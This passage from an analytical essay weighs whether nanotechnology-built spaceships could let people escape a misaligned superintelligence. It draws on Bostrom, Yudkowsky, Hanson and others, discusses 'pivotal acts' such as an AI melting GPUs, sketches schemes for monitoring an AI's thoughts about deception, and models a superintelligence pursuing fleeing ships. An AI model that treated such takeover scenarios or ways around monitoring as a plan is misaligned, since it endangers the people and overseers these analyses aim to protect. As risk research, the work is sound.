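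The escape hedge challenges a different part of the argument, the claim that nanotechnology does little about the dangers of superintelligence. If nanofactories let some people escape a misaligned AI, they would reduce the danger for those people. Bostrom did not discuss this possibility when he compared developing nanotechnology first with developing superintelligence first. The main exception he allowed was that people who thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading humans, rather than by building an AI, would have a reason to want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

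That exception fits den Otter's plan better than the ships do, but it has its own problem. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his view that brain emulation, another name for uploading, probably makes the first transition to machine minds less risky. But people might then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, and it is unclear whether the two together are safer than going straight to AI. Emulation looks more attractive to someone who doubts that ordinary humans can learn to control an AI in time, and less attractive to someone who fears that brain research will instead produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the brain's workings without copying a person.

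### Choosing the order of technologies

Bostrom called his general policy differential technological development. It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, credits Bostrom's paper with the term but not the idea.

The policy starts from the difficulty of enforcing bans. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do limited harm, but Bostrom argued that a single breach of a ban on self-copying weapons could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast each technology develops and perhaps over which comes first. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons, because a secret that many parties share is extremely hard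 to contain.

A supporter of the hedge could cite the same policy in favor of nanofactories, arguing that an escape route is a protective technology. But to fit Bostrom's definition, nanofactories would have to protect people from AI more than they add to the danger. A bulletproof vest easily meets that definition, but a nanofactory can make guns as well as vests, along with the computers on which someone might run the AI.

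In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the choice of which technology to develop first should depend mainly on whether AI would help people deal with nanotechnology and whether nanotechnology would help them deal with AI, and much less on how dangerous each is on its own. As in January 2001, he answered yes to the first question and no to the second, so other things being equal he greatly preferred to have Friendly AI first.

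In 2001, however, he had also assumed that nobody would survive unless AI came first. The 2008 argument works without that assumption, because people who survived nanotechnology would still have AI ahead of them.

Yudkowsky also sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only a small group with enough money, a majoritarian one needs most people, and a unanimous one fails if anyone refuses. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than bringing about global political change.

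A single group could build an early nanofactory and leave in a ship without everyone else's cooperation, which is much of the plan's appeal. But keeping the world free of misaligned superintelligence would require every capable group not to build one, including the people on the ship.

### The people who stay can build it

People on Earth can still build AI after a ship leaves, because the laboratories, researchers and rivalries that were pushing it forward remain. If a thousand people leave a planet of eight billion, the number who could work on AI hardly falls. If those who leave are the ones most worried about AI, the remaining population may be slightly less careful, though with so few passengers the effect would probably be small.

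This part of the objection does not defeat the hedge, since the travellers expected someone to build the AI and left for that reason. But their departure does not make an AI catastrophe less likely, and it protects only the few people who leave.

Nanofactories might let their owners stop other people from building AI, by force or by treaty. If so, the ships would matter much less.

### Nanofactories would make AI easier to build

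Nanofactories would also produce very cheap computers. GiveWell's list of capabilities from *Nanosystems* also includes computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second for each watt of power. A machine that drew 1 kW, about as much as a small electric heater, would perform

10^16 × 1,000 = 10^19 instructions per second.

In March 2000, Yudkowsky estimated that building an AI would take at least 10^17 operations per second, or 10^21 by brute force. If his operations are roughly equivalent to Drexler's instructions, the power needed is small.

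| Power | Instructions per second at Drexler's figure | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 10^17 | Yudkowsky's minimum in 2000 |
| 1 kilowatt | 10^19 | A hundred times his minimum |
| 100 kilowatts | 10^21 | Enough, he thought, for brute force |

The largest of these machines also appears on Drexler's list, as a compact parallel computer performing 10^15 MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^21 instructions per second. Another item is cooling a system of about one cubic centimetre that gives off roughly 100 kW of heat.

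All these figures come from theory. Drexler's logic gates would each lose less than 10^-21 joules when they switch, but erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The gates can lose so little energy only if the computer mostly avoids erasing information, an approach called reversible computing that ordinary computers don't use.

The figure of 10^19 instructions per second also cannot be read as 10^19 training operations per second. People measure AI training in floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. A simple processor might need many instructions for one such operation, while a modern AI chip can perform thousands of operations with a single instruction. Moving data between memory and processors can also take longer than the arithmetic.

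The conclusion holds even if the conversion is far off. A training run of 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2023, would take the 1 kW machine 11.6 days if one instruction did the work of one operation, and about 32 years if each operation took a thousand instructions. But even in the slower case, the owner of a nanofactory could make a thousand of these machines, which together would draw one megawatt and finish in 11.6 days. Cheap computers would remove one of the main costs of building an AI, but they would not guarantee one, because they would not supply training data or better methods.

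Making AI easier to build could make it more dangerous as well as bring it sooner. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI requires no fixed amount of hardware, and that the minimum understanding needed to build it falls as hardware improves. Evolution, the extreme case, produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error with no understanding. Making an AI friendly does require understanding, so better hardware makes it easier to build an AI without making it safe.

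Yudkowsky described how nanotechnology could lead to an unfriendly AI even if people handled it well. In his scenario, a benign international consortium develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents, builds defences against hostile replicators and restricts access to the most dangerous equipment. Nanocomputers spread anyway, perhaps because nobody thought to restrict them, and someone uses them to build an unfriendly AI by brute force. Yudkowsky was especially worried because powerful computers would be among the earliest and easiest products of nanotechnology, and would seem among the safest.

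Umbrello and Baum consider the speed of takeoff, in which an AI would improve itself or design better successors until it became superintelligent. A faster takeoff would leave people less time to train the AI to behave well, and faster computers could speed it up. Umbrello and Baum quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a very fast takeoff is very unlikely but expects it to become more likely as supporting technologies advance. He therefore wants advanced AI to arrive as early as possible relative to nanotechnology.

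Cheap hardware would also let more groups develop AI. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that this would probably make races between developers worse and agreements harder to reach. Small teams might have no money for safety work and would be harder for inspectors to track. In his worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Drexler's 10-watt machine would come close to that if Yudkowsky was right in 2000 about the minimum hardware needed.

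Faster progress in AI would also shorten the gap, which would leave less time to prepare the ships.

### The people who leave can build it too

The travellers take their nanofactories with them, so they can still make nanocomputers and would have strong reasons to use them. Billy Brown pointed out in 1999 that a small colony needs clever machines to make up for its lack of workers, and den Otter planned to build a self-improving AI if everything else failed.

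A single ship might well control this risk. Its crew could ban certain research and share control of all the large computers, and a few hundred people in a sealed habitat would find it hard to keep secrets. The risk is harder to control with many colonies over a long time. Suppose each independent group has a 0.1% chance per year of building a misaligned superintelligence. Over a century, the chance that a single group builds one is 9.5%, and the chance that at least one of ten groups does is 63%.

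Spreading out normally protects people, because a disaster that kills one colony may spare the others. But each new colony is also another place where someone could build a misaligned superintelligence. Whether the extra colonies help or harm depends on whether a superintelligence built in one could reach the rest.

### When the hedge would be worth it

A simple calculation, made up for illustration and not taken from any of these authors, can show how large the chance of escape would have to be. Let a be the chance that superintelligence is misaligned, and assume for now that it is the same in either order. Let n be the chance of a fatal nanotechnology catastrophe in the gap. Let e be the chance that some people escape a misaligned superintelligence by leaving. If AI comes first and is aligned, assume it also prevents the nanotechnology catastrophe. Then the chances that humanity survives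 are

AI first: 1 − a

Nanotechnology first: (1 − n) × (1 − a + ae)

With a at 50% and n at 20%, AI first gives a 50% chance of survival. Nanotechnology first gives 40% plus 0.4 × e, which is better only if e is more than 25%. In general, nanotechnology first is better when

e > [n / (1 − n)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]

The right-hand side is the odds of a nanotechnology catastrophe divided by the odds that AI is misaligned. The table gives the smallest useful chance of escape for other values. McAleese mentions all three values of a. The 10% is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI this century. The 50% is McAleese's own guess for a superintelligence built in 2022, and the 90% is his guess for one built without any alignment work (research on giving AI the right goals).

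| Chance AI is misaligned (a) | n = 1% | n = 5% | n = 20% | n = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 25% | Never worth it |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% |

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly go wrong can favour the hedge even if escape is unlikely, but a person who thinks it will probably go well would need nanotechnology to be very safe to favour it. This may explain how reasonable people reach opposite conclusions even when they agree about the prospects of escape by spacecraft.

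The value of e is hard to estimate. The travellers need enough time to leave, and they need to stay out of the AI's reach. If they had a 50% chance of leaving in time and, having left, a 50% chance of staying out of reach, e would be 25%, and the two orders would tie on the middle row with n at 20%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether 50% is too high for the chance of staying out of reach.

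Several of the assumptions may not hold, including that a is the same in both orders. If cheap nanocomputers raised a from 50% to 60% on the nanotechnology-first path, the required chance of escape would rise from 25% to 37.5%.

Another assumption is that an aligned AI removes all the danger from nanotechnology. If a 10% chance of catastrophe remained even with the AI's help, the survival chance for AI first would fall to 45%, and e would only have to exceed 12.5%. If the AI gave no help and the danger stayed at 20%, any chance of escape would favour building nanotechnology first. Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that superintelligence would make nanotechnology safer.

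The calculation also understates the ships' value in one respect, because they might save people from a nanotechnology catastrophe too, as den Otter originally intended. Some of the catastrophes counted in n would then have survivors.

The calculation's largest omission is the number of people who survive. It treats a world in which a thousand people escape and eight billion die as just as good as one in which nobody dies. This can be corrected by multiplying e, the chance of escape, by a weight w, the value of the small group's survival compared with everyone's. Someone who cares mainly that humanity continues might set w at 0.5, which would double the required chance of escape from 25% to 50%. Someone who simply counts lives among those now alive would set w at about one in eight million, and even certain escape would not be enough.

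### Using the gap for alignment research

A better reply to Bostrom than the ships is that if people had a long period with nanotechnology but without superintelligence, they could use it to learn how to align an AI. That would lower a for everyone, including those who stay on Earth.

McAleese's analysis gives a way to estimate the benefit. He guesses that alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point per year. If the risk starts at 50%, solving the problem would take roughly 50 years at that rate. He calls these estimates very uncertain. He notes that returns could diminish as researchers use up the easier ideas, but he guesses that progress would be roughly linear.

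McAleese then compares that yearly gain with the risk a year's delay would add. Some risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up for as long as people remain exposed to them. Using Ord's figures, he estimates that these total only about 0.003% per year, roughly 1/300 of the gain from alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he says, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

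New technologies differ because each could suddenly raise the risk when it arrives. McAleese estimates their total risk this century, excluding AI, at about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. He considers the strategy of building AI first so that it can deal with the others, much as Bostrom proposed. His main objection is that hurrying AI leaves less time to align it, which could cancel the benefit or make things worse.

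His analysis supports delaying AI but not hurrying nanotechnology. He would slow all the risky technologies together, including nanotechnology, and develop advanced nanotechnology only once an aligned superintelligence existed to help.

The survival formula shows how much research the reply would need. With no chance of escape and n still at 20%, nanotechnology first beats AI first only if research lowers a from 50% to below 37.5%, which would take twelve and a half extra years at McAleese's rate. Those years would also have to be fairly safe. When a is 50%, a year of research that lowers it by one point is worthwhile only if the chance of a nanotechnology catastrophe that year is below about 2%. This limit is higher than McAleese's limit of about 1% for an extra year without superintelligence, because AI would have destroyed half of the worlds lost to nanotechnology anyway.

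A deeper problem with the reply is that the gap can lengthen either because AI arrives later or because nanotechnology arrives sooner, and only a later AI gives researchers more time. If superintelligence were due in 2040, moving the first nanofactory from 2038 to 2030 would lengthen the gap from two years to ten, but alignment researchers would still have until 2040. If nanocomputers then brought AI forward to 2035, the gap would still be longer than the original two years, but the researchers would have five fewer years to work.

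Nanotechnology could make up for this if it improved the research itself. Uploaded researchers might run faster than biological ones and work in many copies. McAleese thinks that people made more intelligent by genetic engineering would speed up alignment more than AI development, because developers might build a superintelligence by trial and error, while aligning one may take more foresight and abstract thought. The same could be true of uploads. But nanotechnology would have to produce working uploads well before its computers produced an AI, and Yudkowsky's 1999 timetable allowed only one year for that, even before he took nanocomputers into account.

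Umbrello and Baum come closest to defending nanotechnology. They object that Bostrom, who in 2014 repeated his case for developing AI first, assumes nanotechnology would do net harm unless an AI guided it. They think it might do net good. Cheap solar cells and machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air could solve most of the problem of climate change, and states with cheap precision weapons might give up nuclear ones. They weigh these benefits against the risks of violence by rogue states and terrorists and of a faster AI takeoff. They tentatively conclude that the benefits are larger, partly because climate change is a well-established risk and the risk from AI is more speculative.

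If Umbrello and Baum are right about nuclear weapons, n should be a net figure, with any reduction in the chance of nuclear war subtracted from the new dangers. That would strengthen the case for the hedge. Their overall verdict supports it much less, because a stable climate does little good for people whom a misaligned superintelligence is about to kill. They also accept that the total could turn negative if the risk from AI takeoff proved relatively large, as anyone who wants an escape from superintelligence presumably believes it is.

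They do name one way early nanotechnology might reduce the danger from AI. Tiny, cheap sensors could help governments find every group developing AI and check that it was taking precautions. They warn that such surveillance would threaten privacy and strain relations between states, and might do more harm than good. But it could delay AI or make its arrival safer, which neither an earlier nanofactory nor a departing ship would do.

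## Whether the first owners of nanofactories could stop others building AI, from 2008

Cheap sensors might help a government find every group developing AI, but it would still need power over those groups to stop them. The owners of the first nanofactories might have that power, which suggests a reply to Bostrom's objection that AI would still have to be built after nanotechnology. Whether they would have it depends on how far ahead one owner could get, and for how long.

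### How a small lead could grow

Yudkowsky took up the question in *Total Nano Domination* in November 2008, during a long public debate with Robin Hanson about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. He began by observing that engineers use computers to design better computers, yet no company or country had ever turned a lead in computing into control of everything else. He attributed this partly to dependence on suppliers. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart could improve his own software, but he had to buy chips and electricity and could not make either better or cheaper.

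A firm in that position gains only on the work it does itself. If purchases make up half its costs, doing the rest for free only halves the total. A full nanofactory would escape this limit because it could make its own parts and solar cells and take raw materials from its surroundings. Its owner could then use each improvement to produce the next one without waiting for a supplier. Yudkowsky compared this to compound interest.

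Yudkowsky then imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one of them finishing a week early. He gave several reasons why a week's lead might not be enough, even though Robert Freitas had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread across the Earth in two days. The winner would have no new weapons or surveillance until somebody designed them, and its rivals would still have nuclear missiles. Self-copying would also develop gradually. A factory might make 25% of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside, and by then its rivals would have machines nearly as good.

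He thought nanotechnology might arrive gradually, mainly because it would be hard to design. In his view, Drexler had been properly cautious throughout *Nanosystems* except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that parts fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want.

Yudkowsky thought the race would become less stable once uploads could do the designing. Suppose one country has working uploads a day before its rivals. On nanocomputers, the uploads might run ten thousand times as fast as a human and do more than a year of work in an hour. If they use that year to become ten times faster, they can do more than a decade of work in the next hour. A one-day lead could then become impossible to close.

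He thought somebody would probably use a nanocomputer to build an unfriendly AI by brute force instead, a view he also took in his paper on global risk from the same year. The owner in his story needs time to become dominant using nanocomputers, and anyone else who gets one can use that time to build the AI.

### Whether a factory can leave the economy

Hanson replied by reposting part of an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), which argued that futurists expect future technologies to be far more independent of the rest of the world than they are likely to be. His examples included space colonies and Drexler's nanofactories. Besides controlling atoms, such a factory would have to automate all of manufacturing in one machine, including quality control, waste and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would take much more advanced AI than anyone had. He accepted that small isolated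 groups were becoming more capable, but argued that small groups that traded were too, and remained far ahead.

Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually, but he expected the inside of a nanofactory to end up like that of a computer chip, which has to run unattended because it performs too many operations for anyone to supervise. Hanson answered that automation does not require local production, since different groups could each automate one kind of work and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does its hard calculations itself, although sending them to a distant specialised processor would cost almost nothing. Hanson thought computing and manufacturing were each reasonably well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew in which direction future conditions would change them.

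Hanson returned to the subject on 2 December. *Seq Rerun Whither Manufacturing* summarises his post as arguing that where people make things depends on the advantages and disadvantages of large scale, and that nanotechnology gives no general reason to expect a boom in local production. The Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea, quotes him as saying that people seem to picture a fridge-sized appliance that makes anything from a few "toner cartridges". He thought they were generalising too much from the personal computer.

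In *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), however, Hanson had granted that a local plant able to copy itself within a year might give a large and sudden cost advantage to the first company or military power to develop it. The size of the advantage would depend on earlier production costs, and its suddenness on how long the plant took to copy itself.

Hanson's doubts about self-sufficiency apply to the ships as well as the monopoly. He noted that colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to make self-sufficient than colonies in space, and that few people showed any interest in building them. If a nanofactory still needs the world economy, its owner cannot outgrow that economy and the travellers cannot live without it. Anyone who thinks the escape could work has to assume nearly complete self-sufficiency, and so has to take seriously the kind of race Yudkowsky described.

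Hanson also worried about how people would behave in such a race. In *Total Tech Wars*, posted two days after Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that people can describe any important new technology as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in one. Such a group shares nothing and tolerates little dissent, and its rivals may then have to do the same. Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and called the situation "winner take all", which need not involve fighting. He thought these technologies would lead to that outcome unless somebody found a way to prevent it.

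Hanson's warning seems more relevant to a ban on AI. A nanofactory owner who planned to close every other AI project would be planning to overrule every government that wanted one. Those governments could reasonably treat the plan as an act of war, even if the owner didn't call it one.

### Fast copying and slow machines

In *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, the futurist Michael Anissimov imagined somebody finishing a 10 kg nanofactory on 1 January 2020. It copies itself in 15 hours, and every copy does the same. After 28 rounds, or about 18 days, there are more than 200 million factories, and Anissimov allowed another week to deliver them to households. Together they could make 2.3 billion tonnes of goods a year. He admitted that early factories would probably need a lot of power and feedstock, which would delay the growth. But he doubted that anyone would mass-produce a factory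 until its power needs were fairly low and it could use impure materials.

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, disputed Anissimov's prediction that a "near-exponential flood" of nanofactories would follow the first widely adopted model unless copying was seriously restricted. In an article for the Foresight Institute, Hall wrote that he expected early nanofactories to be expensive and unreliable. Skilled scientists would have to take each one through thousands of steps to make a single product from a narrow range, and a factory would probably break down before it could copy itself. He compared owning one to owning ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946. Even an advanced nanofactory would be like a modern supercomputer delivered to 1946 without software. He expected development to take decades and many generations of machines.

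The table shows how much depends on the copying time if nothing else limits growth and both sides start with one factory. The last column gives the time for 28 doublings.

| Copying time | After a one-week lead, the leader has | After a 30-day lead, the leader has | Time for one stolen factory to become over 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours (Anissimov's example) | About 2,400 times as many factories | As many as materials and energy allow | 18 days |
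| 10 days | 1.6 times as many | 8 times as many | 9 months |
| 1 year (the slowest case in Hanson's 2003 definition) | 1% more | 6% more | 28 years |

If Anissimov is right about the speed of copying, a one-week lead is enormous, but the monopoly could end within three weeks of somebody stealing, selling or reinventing a single factory. If an owner has 500 factories and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ending up with someone else, the chance of losing at least one in the first year is 39%. If copying takes a year, a stolen factory does much less harm, but the owner has little extra power to stop anyone.

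A ban on AI would fail if even one group had a nanofactory, a good enough computer design and the knowledge to use them. In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, from the 1990s, Hanson doubted that self-copying devices would give everyone an independent life, partly because free designs might be much worse than private ones. That is a fair objection to a prediction about everybody, but it doesn't rule out one group having what it needs to break a ban.

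The owner might try to avoid this problem by acting during the first week, before anyone else had a factory. That would require finished designs for weapons and surveillance on the first day, and Yudkowsky had given the lack of such designs as a reason a week might not be enough. Another possibility is to lock the factories. Anissimov wanted a central authority to approve every product design under worldwide rules. Factories that could not make computers or unlocked copies could spread without helping anyone build AI. But the locks would have to withstand tampering by millions of owners, and the authority would need worldwide power before the factories spread.

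Hall thought the fastest progress in nanotechnology would very likely come from the major governments that already had nuclear weapons. He saw no real reason for them to upset the existing order, and expected nanotechnology to make it easier for them to watch for rivals. Governments can close laboratories in their own countries with laws and police, so they mainly lack an agreement to do it everywhere. Hall also thought that fairly capable AI would exist by the time nanofactories worked, and would help people design products for them. If so, the owners of nanofactories would depend on the kind of technology they were trying to stop others building.

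### Pivotal acts

Later writers on AI risk made this dependence part of the plan. They discussed using an AI to design nanotechnology that would stop other AI projects, and called this kind of action a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the reference site Arbital, which defines the term more broadly as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The post's author first heard people discuss the term in 2020. The term became more common after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a series of conversations in 2021.

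The wiki page *Pivotal act* takes its nanotechnology example from a discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the example, someone builds self-copying machines that can work in the open air and uses them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky has said that he has a simpler and less fraught task in mind but chooses not to name it.

Yudkowsky has explained why he would limit the AI to nanotechnology. A group would train it to work on only that application. It would not be supposed to think about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. If monitoring showed that it had started to, an alarm would go off and the group would shut down the whole line of research. Just interrupting that train of thought would not be enough, because a later one might escape detection. Yudkowsky expected this approach to fail, but he thought it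 was much safer than having several AIs watch each other for signs of deception, since those AIs would have to think about deception constantly.

In this plan, a highly capable AI comes before nanotechnology, so people have to trust an AI before they have any nanofactories. The hedge depends on the opposite order, and the plan therefore doesn't support the claim that nanotechnology should come first. An owner who had nanofactories but no such AI would still have to rely on human designers, whose slowness made a small lead doubtful in 2008.

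The plan also requires the group to trust the AI. If it can design machines that human engineers cannot, those engineers will struggle to check the designs for hidden functions. It may also be impossible to keep the AI from reasoning about people, because they would hide or change their chips and a good design would have to anticipate that. A group that could reliably confine the AI and verify its work would already have solved a large part of the safety problem.

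Some critics doubt that intelligence would be enough to build nanofactories. Published experiments on very small structures come from different laboratories with different equipment, and they leave many possibilities open. Even a superintelligence might need new experiments, intermediate machines and a lot of physical labour before it could build anything decisive. Yudkowsky answers that living cells and known physics give good grounds for confidence that much stronger molecular machines are possible. But this is little help in estimating how quickly a group could get them, and the plan needs them before a rival finishes its own AI.

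A laboratory that plans to disable other countries' computers risks war before it acts, because a government that learns of the plan has a reason to seize or attack the laboratory first. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in 2008, when he asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia was a year away from self-copying nanotechnology. A group that succeeded would face angry governments, which could build new chip factories. To keep AI stopped, the group might have to do much of what a world government does.

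Supporters have suggested gentler versions, such as persuasion by AI, or long-lasting machines that disable GPUs and do almost nothing else. People might get round these machines by designing chips that the machines don't recognise. Even a temporary stop could be valuable. If someone expected a misaligned superintelligence in two years, a ten-year delay would give them six times as long to work on alignment.

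Another question is who gave the group the right to decide. Yudkowsky's 2008 follow-up, *Singletons Rule OK*, concerned a singleton, a single power that controls the whole future. One reader replied that any such power is absolute, however people try to control it, and that this terrified him. A critic commenting on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objected on more practical grounds that the idea of pivotal acts encourages people to look for heroic actions, while people mostly improve the safety of complex systems in other ways.

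The usual reply is that everyone would otherwise die, and that people who survive under an illegitimate power may later be able to replace it. This is a serious argument if the group is right about the danger and right to trust its own AI. But the groups most willing to act will tend to be the most confident about both, and some of them will be wrong.

### A treaty that depends on scarce chips

An agreement between governments would have a better claim to legitimacy and would not require an AI to invent anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could build it safely. The proposal comes from MIRI, the organisation whose conversations popularised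 the pivotal act.

The agreement would sort AI training runs by the total number of calculations they use, counted in floating-point operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors might manage this because frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues say that tracking new chips depends on the supply chain being concentrated.

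The agreement would also restrict research. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, work that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 after a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Some would probably slip through. When a reader asked Yudkowsky in 2008 about slowing AI down, he pointed out that removing 90% of the researchers would not make the work take ten times as long, because it depends on the few best ones. (The reader had also asked whether he should want AI programmers killed. He replied that he had ethics.)

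If a government broke the agreement, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt that government's projects. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse central control of chips and the monitoring of researchers. But they argue that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

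Widespread nanofactories would undo the part of this system that depends on scarce chips. In 2008 Hanson used shipyards to illustrate the general point about monitoring. If only three yards can build the best ships, an inspector has to watch three yards, but if thousands can, the job is much harder. A reader answered that secrecy also becomes harder when a project needs many yards, because more managers have to keep quiet. That would help inspectors if an AI needed a large share of the world's factories, but with nanocomputers it might need only one small machine.

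The permitted cluster of 16 chips shows the difference. Each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed the cluster would reach the prohibited level after

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. On Drexler's theoretical figures, a single 1 kW nanocomputer might take only 28 hours, as would a thousand of them if each operation needed a thousand instructions. Inspectors could no longer count chips as they left a few factories, and electricity use would give much less away.

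Some of the system would survive, because whistleblowers and interviews do not depend on how people make chips, and governments could try to license nanofactories in place of chips. But one unlicensed nanofactory can make more nanofactories, which an AI chip cannot do, so the licensing would have to begin before the machines spread. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that supply chains will loosen and hardware will become more widespread. Early nanofactories outside anyone's control would be a setback for people who hope to stop AI by treaty.

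### What a successful ban would do to the case for leaving

The more likely the owner of the first nanofactories is to stop AI, the less need there is to flee from it. The value of the hedge is proportional to p, the chance that a misaligned superintelligence destroys those who stay. If the owner has a chance s of permanently stopping every AI project, p falls to p × (1 − s). For example, if p is 50% and s is 90%, the chance of destruction falls to 5%, and the ships are worth a tenth as much. An owner who was certain to succeed would have no reason to flee from AI, though other people might want to get away from the owner.

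The ships keep most of their value where a ban is least likely to work, which is when nanofactories spread quickly and no one can control them. Many groups could then have the means to leave, but many could also build the superintelligence, so the travellers might have only a short head start.

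## Whether people who leave could outrun a superintelligence, from about 2010

A short head start might be enough if the travellers were fast and nothing could go much faster. In 2010, members of the LessWrong forum were comparing nanotechnology and AI in a way that leads naturally to this idea. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post critical of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), had drawn over 500 comments by January 2011. A related post of 1 November 2010, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked the institute to explain why it put friendly AI first, with probabilities that outsiders could check.

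In the discussion, one reader asked why nanotechnology wasn't the more likely danger and therefore the bigger one. Someone replied that this depended mostly on which was easier to build, and that they couldn't predict the answer. But they gave two reasons for fearing AI more. The first was that almost any mistake in a powerful AI could be fatal, while the danger of grey goo comes mainly from its ability to copy itself. The second was that an engineer building a self-copying machine would find it hard to overlook the risk. Other readers doubted that Drexler's machines were possible.

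One can reconstruct a speed-based version of the escape argument from this comparison. A superintelligence would start in one place, presumably Earth, and could not send anything faster than light. People who left at a large fraction of light speed before anyone switched it on might stay ahead of whatever it sent after them.

Many people who worried about AI thought trying to outrun a superintelligence was hopeless. In *Neat, I'm a contrarian*, a comment on Arbital, someone who favoured settling Mars took it as obvious that being off Earth would give essentially no protection from an unfriendly AI. The commenter wanted a settlement because a dense community of able people might be better at aligning AI in the first place. The pessimism seems right for Mars, which is never more than about 45 minutes away at half the speed of light. It is harder to say whether it is right for a ship that keeps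 going.

### The catch-up time

Let the travellers leave Earth at speed v, and let the pursuer leave t years later at a higher speed w. When the pursuer launches, the travellers are a distance vt ahead. It closes that distance at a rate of w − v, so it reaches them after

T = vt / (w − v)

counting from its own launch. Relativity doesn't change this sum as long as all the times, distances and speeds are the ones that an observer on Earth would measure. The table assumes a ten-year head start and writes c for the speed of light.

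| Travellers' speed | Pursuer's speed | Time from pursuer's launch to capture | Distance from Earth at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 2.5 years | 1.25 light-years |
| 0.1c | 0.99c | 1.1 years | 1.1 light-years |
| 0.5c | 0.8c | 17 years | 13 light-years |
| 0.8c | 0.99c | 42 years | 42 light-years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 1,100 years | 1,099 light-years |

The results are proportional to the head start, so one year in place of ten would divide every time and distance by ten.

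A ship travelling at 0.1c does badly however the pursuer is engineered. If the pursuer travels at close to light speed, the ship needs nine years of head start for each year it stays free after the pursuit begins. Yudkowsky's 1999 timetable put spaceships four and a half years before AI. At 0.1c, that head start would give the travellers about six months once the pursuit began.

The last row looks much better. Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, so the 1,110 years between departure and capture would be about 157 years for the people on board. Nobody who left would live to see the pursuer, unless nanotechnology had greatly extended their lives.

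If the travellers' speed v is at least the pursuer's speed w, the pursuer never catches up, even if the travellers left only a week ahead. They therefore gain far more from matching the pursuer's speed than from leaving a few years earlier.

### Stopping somewhere

Most travellers would want to settle eventually, and then they are no longer running. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, analysed what happens when two groups compete to settle the universe. A ship that leaves later but travels faster arrives first over a distance L if its delay is shorter than

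L × (1/v − 1/w)

The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away. Travellers at 0.1c would take 42 years to get there and a pursuer at 0.5c would take 8.4, so the travellers would need a head start of at least 33.6 years to arrive first. Over very long distances, tiny differences in speed decide who arrives first. Sandberg calculates that for a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, it is worth waiting a year to travel about one part in a billion faster.

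In his race, whoever reaches a system first keeps it. He assumes that nobody attacks a settled system, because the owners could destroy its resources before an invader could use them. But he notes that this would not deter an invader that wanted something other than the resources, so it would not deter an AI that wanted the colonists dead.

The colonists might at least see it coming. If the pursuer launches from Earth, the light of the launch reaches a colony at distance d after d/c, and the pursuer arrives after d/w. The warning time is the difference:

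warning = d/w − d/c

A colony 4.2 light-years away would get 5.6 months of warning of a pursuer travelling at 0.9c, because the pursuer would take 4.67 years to arrive and the light from its launch would take 4.2 years. The warning would be 4.2 years at 0.5c, about 15 days at 0.99c, and a day and a half at 0.999c.

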